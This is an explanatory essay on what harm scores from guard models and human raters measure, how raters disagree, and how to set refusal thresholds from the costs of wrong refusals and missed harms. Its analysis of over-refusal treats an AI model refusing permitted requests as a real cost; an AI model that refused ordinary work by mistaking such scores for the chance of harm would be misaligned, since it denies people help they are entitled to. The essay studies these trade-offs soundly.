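# How AI systems should act when harmfulness is uncertain, graded or disputed

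## What does it mean to say that a request is "60% harmful"?

Developers try to make chatbots refuse requests that could help someone do harm and answer the rest. Many requests do not fit cleanly into either group, because people disagree about them or because the possible harm is small or unlikely. The software that screens requests often returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no. A harm score is any number that a system or a person assigns to a request, a response or an action to express how harmful it is. A score of 0.6 can stand for at least four different things, and how a system should act on the score depends on what it measures.

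### How developers screen a chatbot

Developers first train the chatbot itself to avoid harmful answers. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main methods as rewarding the answers that people prefer, training on attempts to trick the model, and removing dangerous knowledge from it. Users still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past this training and draw out a harmful answer. Many systems therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, or the answer before the user sees it. If it flags either one, the system rejects the request or withholds the answer. Because the guard model is separate, it can catch a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot.

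The balance between the two layers varies. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence how Gemini models behave. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because the models' own safety covers most uses. The same page says that protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, always stay on. OpenAI's *Moderation* offers developers scores for user input and generated output, and advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

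Most current guard models are themselves language models, and their scores come from a short calculation. The guard model receives a text with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two permitted answers, z(safe) and z(unsafe), and convert them into a probability:

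p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If the logit for "unsafe" is about 0.85 higher than the logit for "safe", the score is 0.7. The formula has no term for what the user will do with an answer or how many people would object to it, so the score can reflect those things only through the examples developers used to train the guard model.

### From raters' votes to a label

Raters label many of those examples by judging whether, or how much, each one is harmful. When several raters judge the same example, they may disagree. Developers commonly keep one answer, often the majority's, as the gold label, which they treat as correct. The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each option.

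Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, used soft labels. It has scored online comments for "toxicity" since 2017 and, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, shuts down on December 31, 2026. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten crowdsourced raters judged each comment, and if six out of ten called it toxic, the label was 0.6. A majority vote would have given that comment the same label as one that all ten raters called toxic. OpenAI relies more on specialists. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training data that combine real-world material with expert annotation and synthetic examples.

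Gold labels also define a classifier's errors. A false positive is a harmless item that the system treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it treats as harmless. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, collect examples of both. Early versions of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and researchers have found that the service flags counterspeech (speech against hatred). It also systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise.

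### Four quantities behind one number

Suppose a screening tool gives a request a score of 0.6. The score could be the chance that answering the request leads to harm, so that if a chatbot answered it on 1,000 occasions, someone would be harmed on 600 of them. Most people would probably read "60% harmful" this way, but this is the quantity a text classifier is least able to estimate, because it depends on who is asking and what they do afterwards, and the classifier usually has only the words. Hartmann and colleagues raise a related objection to Perspective, which scores a short text without its sender, its target or the surrounding conversation, and so gives the same words the same score everywhere.

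The number could also be the share of people who would call the item harmful. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a Perspective score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. They conclude that a score does not correspond to the prevalence of toxic comments, their severity, or agreement among raters. A model can learn from shares of raters and still return numbers that are not shares, which helps reconcile the two accounts.

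An older study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), gives Hartmann and colleagues qualified support. It compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Higher scores went with more perceived toxicity, but even the highest band of scores contained only about as many toxic comments as benign ones. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic. However, the study counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", which is a stricter test than whether a reader would call it toxic at all.

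On a third interpretation, the number measures how severe the harm would be if it happened. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on evaluating chatbots' safety for real users, rates severity from 1 to 7. Level 1 means essentially no negative consequences, level 4 covers harm from which a person can recover, such as credit damage, and level 7 covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. Microsoft's content filters also grade severity, as safe, low, medium or high, but these levels mostly describe the content. Mild depictions in fiction are rated low, and extremist material is rated high whether or not anybody acts on it. A severity rating therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the text or to its consequences.

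Finally, the number could be the classifier's confidence that the item breaks a written policy. OpenAI defines each of its scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a given category. The "illicit" category, for instance, covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example. In another of its examples, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for "violence". That score may be entirely correct even though looking at the frame harms nobody, because the category includes depictions of violence.

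This kind of confidence also depends on which policy the classifier has learned. Jigsaw told the public that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the model learned a broader rule than the public one. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the judgments it makes with 0.7 confidence are right seven times in ten.

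Google's documentation describes filters that return two of the four quantities, a probability score for how likely a response is to belong to a harm category and a severity score for how great the possible harm is. Either can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, a blocked response has a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe. One of Google's interfaces blocks on probability alone and another uses both scores by default, so a text with low probability and high severity could get through the first and be blocked by the second.

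In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much a guard model's confidence can differ from human judgments. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the maximum potential harm), then compared the ratings with the output of WildGuard, a guard model from 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's probabilities differed from the human ratings by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.386 for random guesses. When the researchers used only WildGuard's yes-or-no labels, the average error rose to 0.403, worse than guessing.

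The test was hard because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and WildGuard's developers had trained it to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, not to predict ratings. But the ratings could be predicted to some extent, since GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, missed them by 0.263 without any examples to learn from. The likelier explanation for WildGuard's errors is that confidence in a category and a graded human judgment are different quantities. The two tend to match for extreme requests, which almost everybody condemns and every policy forbids. Li and colleagues complain that safety datasets contain too many of these clear cases, and in such datasets it hardly matters which quantity a score expresses.

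### Scores that combine several quantities

Some researchers combine the quantities on purpose. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, scores a model's response with this formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not. E rates how executable the response is, and N rates how much risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. The formula is transparent, but different situations can produce the same result. A question of the highest severity with a nearly useless answer (H = 5, E = 1, N = 1) scores 1.25, and so does a question of severity 2 with a fairly usable answer (H = 2, E = 3, N = 2). The formula also has no term for how many of the people who ask would act on the answer.

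*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, does combine the likelihood of real-world harm with worst-case severity when it grades responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. The grade is "negligible" if the worst case is mild or the likelihood is extremely low, and "high" if the worst case is grave or a moderate or grave harm is very likely. As worded, the definitions place a grave but extremely unlikely harm in both the lowest grade and the highest. Somebody has to decide whether severity or likelihood takes priority, and readers can't tell from the grade alone which was chosen.

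### An example with invented numbers

A user asks a chatbot how car thieves most often get into cars. The user may be a worried owner, a crime novelist or a thief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one asker in 200 intends theft, 40 of 100 raters call a detailed answer harmful, the raters' mean severity rating is 35 out of 100, and a guard model gives the request a score of 0.7.

| What the number measures | Value | How to check it |
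|---|---|---|
| Chance that harm follows | 0.005 | Find out what askers did afterwards |
| Share of people who call a detailed answer harmful | 0.40 | Ask more people |
| Severity of the harm if it happens | 35 out of 100 | Compare the rating with victims' losses |
| Guard model's confidence that the request breaks a written policy | 0.7 | Have experts apply the policy |

The first value, 0.005, is the share of askers who intend theft. The chance that an answer leads to a theft is probably lower, since many thieves already know the methods and some never act, so 0.005 is a cautious estimate of it. The guard model's score of 0.7 is still 140 times as large. A developer who mistook that score for the chance of harm would think that most people who ask this question go on to steal a car.

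Each value can change while the others stay the same. If the chatbot moved to a forum where thieves exchange tips, the chance of harm might rise tenfold, but the guard model would still return 0.7 because the request's wording would be the same. If the company rewrote its policy to permit general information about crime prevention, a guard model trained on the new policy should give a much lower score, even though askers' intentions would be the same. Raters whose cars had recently been stolen might call the answer harmful more often than other raters would. If insurers began to compensate victims more quickly, each theft would do less damage without becoming less likely.

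The example also shows that whether a decision counts as an error depends on the gold label. Raters consider a detailed answer harmless by 60 to 40, so their gold label is "harmless". A system that blocks every request scoring 0.5 or higher would block this one, which is a false positive against the raters' label. The same block might be correct under a policy like OpenAI's "illicit" category, since an account of how thieves get into cars can easily amount to instruction. A developer could therefore report two different error rates for the same guard model, depending on which label it used.

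### Three ways to use a score

The simplest approach is for the system to block, refuse or intervene when a score reaches a fixed threshold. A second approach is to choose the action with the least expected harm, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results. The third, distributional label modelling, trains a system to predict the spread of human judgments on an item instead of one gold label.

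Distributional label modelling predicts how people will judge a request, while the other two approaches are used to choose an action. For the question about car thieves, an accurate model would predict that about 40 of 100 raters object, and could predict how the severity ratings spread around their mean of 35, but neither prediction settles whether the chatbot should answer. The other two approaches need numbers from elsewhere. A threshold can be applied to any of the four quantities, which makes it easy to apply to the wrong one. Expected harm requires the chance that harm follows and its severity for each action the system could take, including refusal, which has drawbacks for the 199 in 200 askers who do not intend theft. A developer can also combine the approaches, for example by predicting the spread of judgments and then blocking a request when the predicted share of objectors reaches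 a threshold.

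## How much do people disagree about harm, and is the disagreement error?

The car-theft example used an invented split, in which 40 of 100 raters saw harm in a detailed answer and 60 did not. When researchers ask that many real people to judge the same chatbot conversation, they also find plenty of disagreement, and a developer needs to know why. If the 40 misread the instructions, a soft label of 0.4 records their error, which better rater training would remove. If they understood the question and hold a considered view, training them to answer differently would only hide that view.

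### How widely the ratings spread

Most rating projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to study disagreement, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They drew two sets from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters in India and the United States judged the first set of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each. For the second set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

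Raters of the second set judged the chatbot's last response on 16 safety criteria, which covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers recorded that rater's judgment of the conversation as "unsafe". Just over 60% of the 36,400 judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

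The rule for combining the answers affects what the 33% can mean. A single "yes" makes a rating unsafe, whether the rater saw a serious danger or only thought that the chatbot praised a celebrity. The rule also magnifies mistakes. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions about harmless conversations (an invented rate), and these mistakes are independent. With 16 questions per conversation, this fairly careful rater would call 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, of harmless conversations unsafe. Removing hasty raters does little about such mistakes.

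In *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of prompts with a single number, which let them see where on the scale people disagree most. A language model wrote 11 variants of each of 5,692 prompts about AI risks, ranging from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). An algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 variants, aiming to take 64% of them from levels 0.4 to 0.6. The raters used their own values to place each prompt on a scale from 0, represented by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, represented by a question about how to traffic children.

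The ratings rose with the language model's target level, with a rank correlation of 0.59, and varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which tools or objects the academic literature documents most often in self-harm incidents. Either a public health student or someone at risk of self-harm could ask that.

Part of this pattern arises because ratings that average near either end of a scale have less room to differ. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with a mean of m can have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at most √(m(100 − m)), which is about 22 when the mean is 5 and 50 when the mean is 50. There were also very few prompts at the extremes, since the algorithm aimed for 1% at level 0 and 1% at level 1, which is one or two prompts each. The study is therefore better evidence of how people divide over borderline prompts than of how much they agree on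 clear ones.

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons people gave when they rated AI-generated images. The study recruited 637 raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities for 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image. Each rater saw about 50 pairs, so each pair had about 32 raters on average. Raters gave every image two scores on a five-point scale, one for how harmful they found it themselves and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently rated the harm to others higher, by a margin that varied between demographic groups.

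A rater who is asked only "Is this harmful?" has to guess whose harm the researcher means. Two people could see an image the same way and still rate it differently, because one answered for herself and the other for the public. One rater wrote of an image of red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." In their comments, some raters also objected to distorted faces or to an image that didn't match its prompt, which are faults of quality that a developer might not count as harm.

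The comments are a lopsided sample, however. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 raters wrote more than 20 each and together wrote over a third of the total. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to detect moral concerns in the comments, and concluded that "purity", a concern related to disgust, shaped judgments beyond what the guidelines asked for. That finding is weaker because when they tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, only 31% of the posts it tagged for purity had that label.

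### Do groups of people disagree?

Disagreement that came only from carelessness should have little to do with who the raters are. Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within ethnic groups on the 350 conversations and found that it differed between groups, though which group agreed most depended on the measure. By the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, but Latine raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability.

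The two results are compatible because measures of inter-rater reliability usually subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. If 90% of a group's raters answer "safe" to every conversation, the group appears to agree strongly. But shuffling the votes among the conversations would leave the level of agreement almost unchanged, so the group's reliability is close to zero. The groups were also small. After the removals, the pool had between 21 and 25 raters in each of the Asian, Black, Latine and White groups, and 13 multiracial raters.

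Li and colleagues went further and estimated how much of the variation in ratings they could attribute to the prompts and how much to the people. They reported R², the share of the variance in ratings that a statistical model accounts for:

| What the model used | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harmful action | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits, such as education and politics | 2.3% |
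| Raters' traits and the interactions between them | 6.9% |

Prompts that involved direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime, got higher ratings than prompts that involved psychological or social harms. Raters who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media frequently tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Political differences in ratings were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

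People's backgrounds may matter more than the 2.3% suggests. Every rater judged all 150 prompts, and a trait such as education stays the same across them, so traits alone can explain only why some people give higher ratings on average than others. They can't explain why nearly everybody rates child trafficking as more harmful than the weather, and such differences between prompts make up most of the variation, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose that differences between raters' averages made up 15% of all the variance, a figure invented for illustration. Traits alone would then explain about 15% of those differences (2.3 of the 15 percentage points), and traits with their interactions would explain nearly half.

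The 6.9% may also be too high. The model behind it used 24 predictors for only 100 people. Even 24 random predictors would be expected to account for about 24% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings, because a model with that many predictors can fit chance patterns. The researchers used a penalty that discards weak predictors, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. Their trait models also gave a separate baseline to each prompt but not to each rater. One person's 150 ratings therefore counted almost as 150 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of that person's politics, so the reported significance of the traits is likely to be overstated.

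Some of the 72.7% that remains after the 27.3% comes from differences between prompts that the chosen features missed, rather than from disagreement. The rest mixes raters' general strictness, their individual reactions to particular prompts, and slips. Nobody can separate stable reactions from slips in these data, because each of the 100 people rated each of the 150 prompts only once. The ratings of the 350 conversations in DICES have the same limitation. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help a good deal, because a rater who objects to a prompt on principle should object again, while most slips would not recur.

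Some evidence points to stable differences between people. Li and colleagues found that models predict a person's ratings better when researchers adapt them to that person, which would be impossible if all the disagreement were random. They also found that several traits changed how much weight raters gave to particular kinds of harm. Political affiliation, ethnicity and sexual orientation each changed the weight given to harm to children, but the effects were small. Their conclusion that disagreement "is not simply 'noise'" seems right, but nobody yet knows how much of it is noise.

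### When experts and the crowd disagree

DICES also includes expert labels that can be compared with ordinary raters' judgments. Google's in-house trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines that raters follow, gave each of the 350 conversations a gold label. One expert proposed the label and a pool of five verified it. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority vote differed from the experts' label for 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" for 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%.

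Independent mistakes can't explain a gap of that size. Suppose each of the 104 raters had a 30% chance of misjudging a conversation, independently of the others. On average 31 would be wrong, and the chance that half or more would be wrong is less than one in 10,000. So whatever made the majority of raters disagree with the experts in about 119 conversations must have affected many raters in the same way.

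The gap has several possible causes. The experts may have recognised risks that most people miss, such as a coded insult or bad medical advice. They may have applied a stricter rule than the crowd, which would explain why the gap is so one-sided. Or many raters may have misunderstood the same question. The verification step doesn't settle which it was, because an expert who checks a colleague's label is not judging independently, and colleagues who wrote the guidelines together may well overlook the same things.

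### A rule to apply or a view to record

People who build safety systems often treat the experts' label as correct. In their view, a company's written policy already defines what counts as unsafe, so there is a right answer to whether a response breaks it, just as there is to whether a driver broke the speed limit. They therefore think raters who disagree need clearer instructions, more examples or more practice. This approach is useful because a developer can publish the rule, users can predict what the system will refuse, and an auditor can check a decision against the text. These advantages depend on raters applying the policy rather than their personal values.

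The comparison with a speed limit works less well when the policy contains terms such as "unfair" or "controversial". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why a task may have no single correct answer. A task is ambiguous when it leaves out context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vague when a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. More context can resolve the ambiguity. A sharper definition can resolve the vagueness, but somebody has to choose that definition. If a company trains 100 raters to accept its own definition of "stereotype", their agreement with each other will not be evidence that the definition is a good one.

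Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement between raters is information that researchers should keep in their data, training and evaluation. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued for it in 2021 in *Toward a perspectivist turn in ground truthing for predictive computing*. Barbara Plank made a similar case in 2022, using the term "human label variation", which doesn't imply that raters who differ have made an error. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, in *Dealing with Disagreements*, criticised the majority vote in particular, because it removes minority views from the data before a model is trained.

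In the DICES pool, a majority vote could completely hide the view of an ethnic group. If a response insulted multiracial people in a way that only they noticed, all 13 multiracial raters might call it unsafe while the other 91 raters called it safe. The majority label would be "safe", just as it would if the 13 had never taken part. Even the largest ethnic group had only 25 of the 104 raters, so no group could have outvoted the rest. A soft label would show that 12.5% objected, but not that the objectors all came from one group, which is why Aroyo and colleagues published each rater's demographic details with the votes.

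Perspectivists also make assumptions that need defending. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Eve Fleisig, one of the researchers behind *PLURIHARMS*, and colleagues examined what researchers assume about the causes of disagreement. Members of the same demographic group often disagreed with each other in DICES, so it would be a mistake to assume that each group has a single view. A label that claims to give "the Latine view" would leave out the minority among Latine raters, just as the overall vote leaves out the minority among all raters. Traits also explain only a small share of the variance in *PLURIHARMS*, which suggests that a person's background is a poor predictor of their judgment. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they use demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and they say more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs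 from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

*Two contrasting data annotation paradigms for subjective NLP tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) draws a distinction that resolves part of the dispute. In the descriptive paradigm, researchers want to know what people believe, so they encourage raters to answer from their own beliefs and treat disagreement as a finding. In the prescriptive paradigm, researchers want every rater to apply one rule in the same way, so disagreement is a sign that a rater has made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. Both kinds of dataset have legitimate uses, but problems arise when someone collects one kind and uses it as the other, or never decides which kind to collect.

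*PLURIHARMS* is clearly descriptive, since its raters followed their own values. Developers can't use its ratings to check whether a guard model applies a company's policy correctly, because the raters never saw the policy. DICES is harder to classify because its designers recruited a varied crowd to capture different opinions, but also gave them definitions to apply, such as "demonstrably false or outdated" for misinformation. If the crowd mostly reported their beliefs and the experts mostly applied guidelines, the 34% mismatch measures how far Google's guidelines were from what these raters thought, and isn't an error rate for either group.

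The distinction resolves only part of the dispute. A prescriptive dataset needs a rule, and choosing one means favoring some people's beliefs over others'. Developers can use descriptive data to see how many people's judgments a proposed rule would override, and who those people are. The section "Whose judgment should decide when people disagree?" covers which of those judgments should count.

### Separating the causes of a split vote

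Even a well-designed descriptive survey can mislead if it forces people to choose. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, modelled how a rater's opinion turns into a vote. Their immediate concern was judge systems, which are language models that replace human raters in grading other models' output. Developers test a judge system by comparing its grades with people's, so they need to know what the human grades mean.

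The model has three steps. First, each rater has a response set, which is all the answers they would consider reasonable for the item. For a yes-or-no question about harm, the set can be "harmful" alone, "harmless" alone, or both. Differences between raters at this step are differences in how they interpret the item or the question. Second, a rater may make an error, for example through inattention, and act on a response set other than their real one. Third, if the set contains two answers but the form accepts only one, the rater has to pick, and people and language models may lean towards different options.

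In symbols, the observed votes are

O = F × E × θ

where θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, E gives the probability that error turns one set into another, F gives the probability of each vote for each set, and O is the share of votes that each option receives. If nobody makes errors, the formula for a yes-or-no question reduces to

share voting "harmful" = (share who accept only "harmful") + f × (share who accept both)

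where f is the chance that a rater who accepts both answers votes "harmful".

This example uses three invented populations of 200 raters and assumes that raters who accept both answers choose between them by tossing a coin (f = 0.5).

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "harmful" | 120 | 60 | 140 |
| Accept only "harmless" | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Accept both | 0 | 120 | 0 |
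| Error rate | none | none | 1 in 4 |
| Votes for "harmful" | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Votes for "harmless" | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In population B, half of the 120 undecided raters vote "harmful", as do the 60 raters who accept only that answer, for a total of 120 votes. In population C, 140 raters believe the item is harmful and 60 believe it is harmless, but a quarter of each group carelessly votes against its own belief, so "harmful" gets 105 + 15 = 120 votes. All three populations produce a soft label of 0.6, which is the share of raters who voted "harmful". Yet population A is divided into two camps, most of population B could accept either answer, and population C has a 70% majority that looks smaller because of the careless votes.

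A majority vote would give all three populations the same gold label, and so would any threshold applied to the soft label. Guerdan and colleagues proved that this loss of information is general. Even if nobody makes errors, researchers can recover the shares of the response sets from single-choice votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each rater has just one reasonable answer. This is because the short formula has two unknown shares, even when f is known, and a poll gives only one number, the share who voted "harmful".

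Their remedy is to let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. In population A, 60% would tick "harmful" and 40% "harmless". In population B, 90% would tick "harmful" and 70% "harmless". A developer who wants to block an item when at least three-quarters of people consider "harmful" a reasonable answer would block it for population B but allow it for population A. This method wouldn't distinguish population C from population A, though, because the errors in C would produce the same 60% and 40% as the genuine disagreement in A. To detect those errors, researchers would have to ask the same people twice or check their attention in some other way.

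Simulated ratings gave some support to both sides of the dispute about error. With only one rating per item, decisions to allow or suppress an item differed from the decision based on the whole population in 30% of cases. One rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge system as three on an underspecified task, which supports those who want tighter instructions. But even a 30% error rate affected the choice of judge system less than forcing a single answer did. Human error adds noise to the comparison for every candidate system, while a forced choice can favour a system that happens to break ties as people do. Error did distort estimates of how common toxic content is.

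### What the toxicity experiment found

The published results cover 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the most extreme case Guerdan and colleagues report, the standard method, which relies on forced choices, selected a judge system that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

An earlier version of their experiment on toxic comments shows how the gap arises. It tested five language models as candidate judges on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data record whether a rater chose "very toxic", "toxic", or one of the two remaining answers, "not toxic" and "hard to say", but not whether someone in the last group would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers used β for the probability that such a rater would have, and tried several values. For each value, they measured how often a judge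 system's decision to allow or suppress a comment matched the decision that followed from people's response sets, using a cutoff of one half.

| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The standard method, which counts matches with people's most common answer, selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time. Sonnet was the best of the five models for β up to 0.2, but a poor choice for higher values. At 0.4, its decisions matched people's in only 42% of cases, while Mistral Small's matched in all of them. Both models are long out of date, but the reversal would matter just as much for newer ones because it comes entirely from an assumption about the human raters.

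In the same experiment, one measure based on response sets, the mean squared error between the judge's and the people's sets, selected Mistral Small at β = 0, where it was right 6% of the time. Collecting richer ratings therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice if developers compare them in a way that doesn't fit the decision they have to make. β is also a guess, because nobody asked the people who rated Civil Comments whether they would have accepted a second answer. Until someone does, we can't tell which row of the table describes them.

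### The objection that harm is not up for a vote

Critics can object that polling raters measures opinions about harm rather than harm itself. If a chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas, the gas is equally poisonous whether 90% or 10% of raters call the answer safe. If 90% do, the resulting soft label of 0.1 for harm would reflect the raters' ignorance of chemistry. On this argument, developers should consult chemists instead of polling raters.

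The objection is right about the chance of harm and, for physical injuries, its severity. Those are facts, and votes are at best weak evidence for them. But the objection applies equally to majority votes. A developer who turns ten raters' answers into a gold label of "harmless" also lets a vote decide, and discards the dissent even if it came from the only rater who knew some chemistry. Someone who keeps the whole distribution can at least notice the dissent and ask an expert. If the experts in DICES were right about the conversations they called unsafe, the crowd's majority missed the danger in 30% of the set.

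Perspectivists can also reply that they record judgments of harm without claiming that those judgments create it. If 40 of 100 people object to an answer, that is a fact about those people, whether or not they are right. For some harms, people's reactions are also part of the harm. Much of the damage an insult does is the humiliation people feel, and a chemist or a policy specialist has no special knowledge of what that feels like. Even for these harms, the majority's reactions don't cancel the injury to others. If 91 raters feel nothing and 13 feel degraded, the 91 have accurately reported only their own reactions.

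Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Two raters may both believe that an answer about self-harm methods will help many students and that one reader in 10,000 will misuse it, yet disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk. Neither is making an error that a chemist, a longer policy document or a second round of ratings could correct. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would have to ask raters separately what they expect to happen and how bad they think it would be. DICES and *PLURIHARMS* both combine the two questions in a single judgment.

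## When is a threshold the right rule, and where should it lie?

Whatever raters mean by their votes, a chatbot has to do something with the request. A threshold reduces that choice to a single comparison. Under some conditions no other rule does better, even though a threshold seems crude given how varied human judgment is. In those cases, a short calculation shows where the threshold should lie.

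### The case for a fixed line

With a threshold, the same score always leads to the same action, whoever sent the message. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, says that clear rules in general are predictable and easy to check, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. It adds that rules also have drawbacks, such as failing to cover unforeseen situations.

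Thresholds are also fast and easy to audit. A computer can compare a score with a threshold almost instantly, so a company can screen every message. An auditor who has the stored scores can reconstruct each past decision and count how many would have changed with a different threshold, which is impossible when the decisions came from a human moderator's unrecorded judgment.

Another advantage of a threshold is that it can be fixed early. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for an AI company to decide, once it has seen the risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. They are discussing how much risk to accept when releasing a model, a much larger decision than whether to answer one request, but the same reasoning applies to a product team under pressure to refuse less. They also warn that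 a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so people under pressure may lower the estimates instead of changing the limit.

A threshold also guarantees equal treatment only to people with equal scores, and people in the same situation may get different scores. It would have consistently applied Perspective's early error in scoring the sentence "I am a gay man" to everyone who wrote it.

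### Deriving the threshold from costs

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out where the threshold should lie when one kind of error is worse than the other. The calculation uses three numbers: p, the probability that a request is harmful; C_fp, the loss from refusing a harmless request; and C_fn, the loss from answering a harmful one. The losses can be in any unit, such as money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, and correct decisions are assumed to cause no loss.

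If the system refuses, it makes an error only when the request is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it answers, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Refusing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), and therefore

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The right-hand side is the threshold. When p equals the threshold, both actions have the same expected loss. If a system has only these two actions, knows p correctly and faces the same losses for every request, no rule has a lower expected loss than this threshold rule.

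The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. A developer who keeps 0.5 because it was the default is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a wrong refusal is exactly as bad as a missed harm. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a wrong refusal is nine times as bad as a missed harm.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For a chatbot, C_fn should include only the harm that refusing a harmful request would prevent. Suppose a thief would do 100 units of damage with the chatbot's answer and 80 without it, because he would find the methods elsewhere. Refusing him prevents only 20 units. If a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, whereas counting all 100 units would put it at 1/101, or about 0.0099.

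### Which number belongs in the formula

In the car-theft example, let a wrong refusal cost 1 and an answer to a would-be thief cost 100, this time counting only the damage that a refusal would have prevented. The threshold is then 0.0099. The example's chance of misuse, share of objecting raters and guard score all lie between 0 and 1, so the formula will accept any of them:

| Number used as p | Value | Calculated cost of answering | Calculated cost of refusing | Cheaper action |
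|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | Answer |
| Share of raters who object | 0.4 | 40 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Guard model's score | 0.7 | 70 | 0.3 | Refuse |

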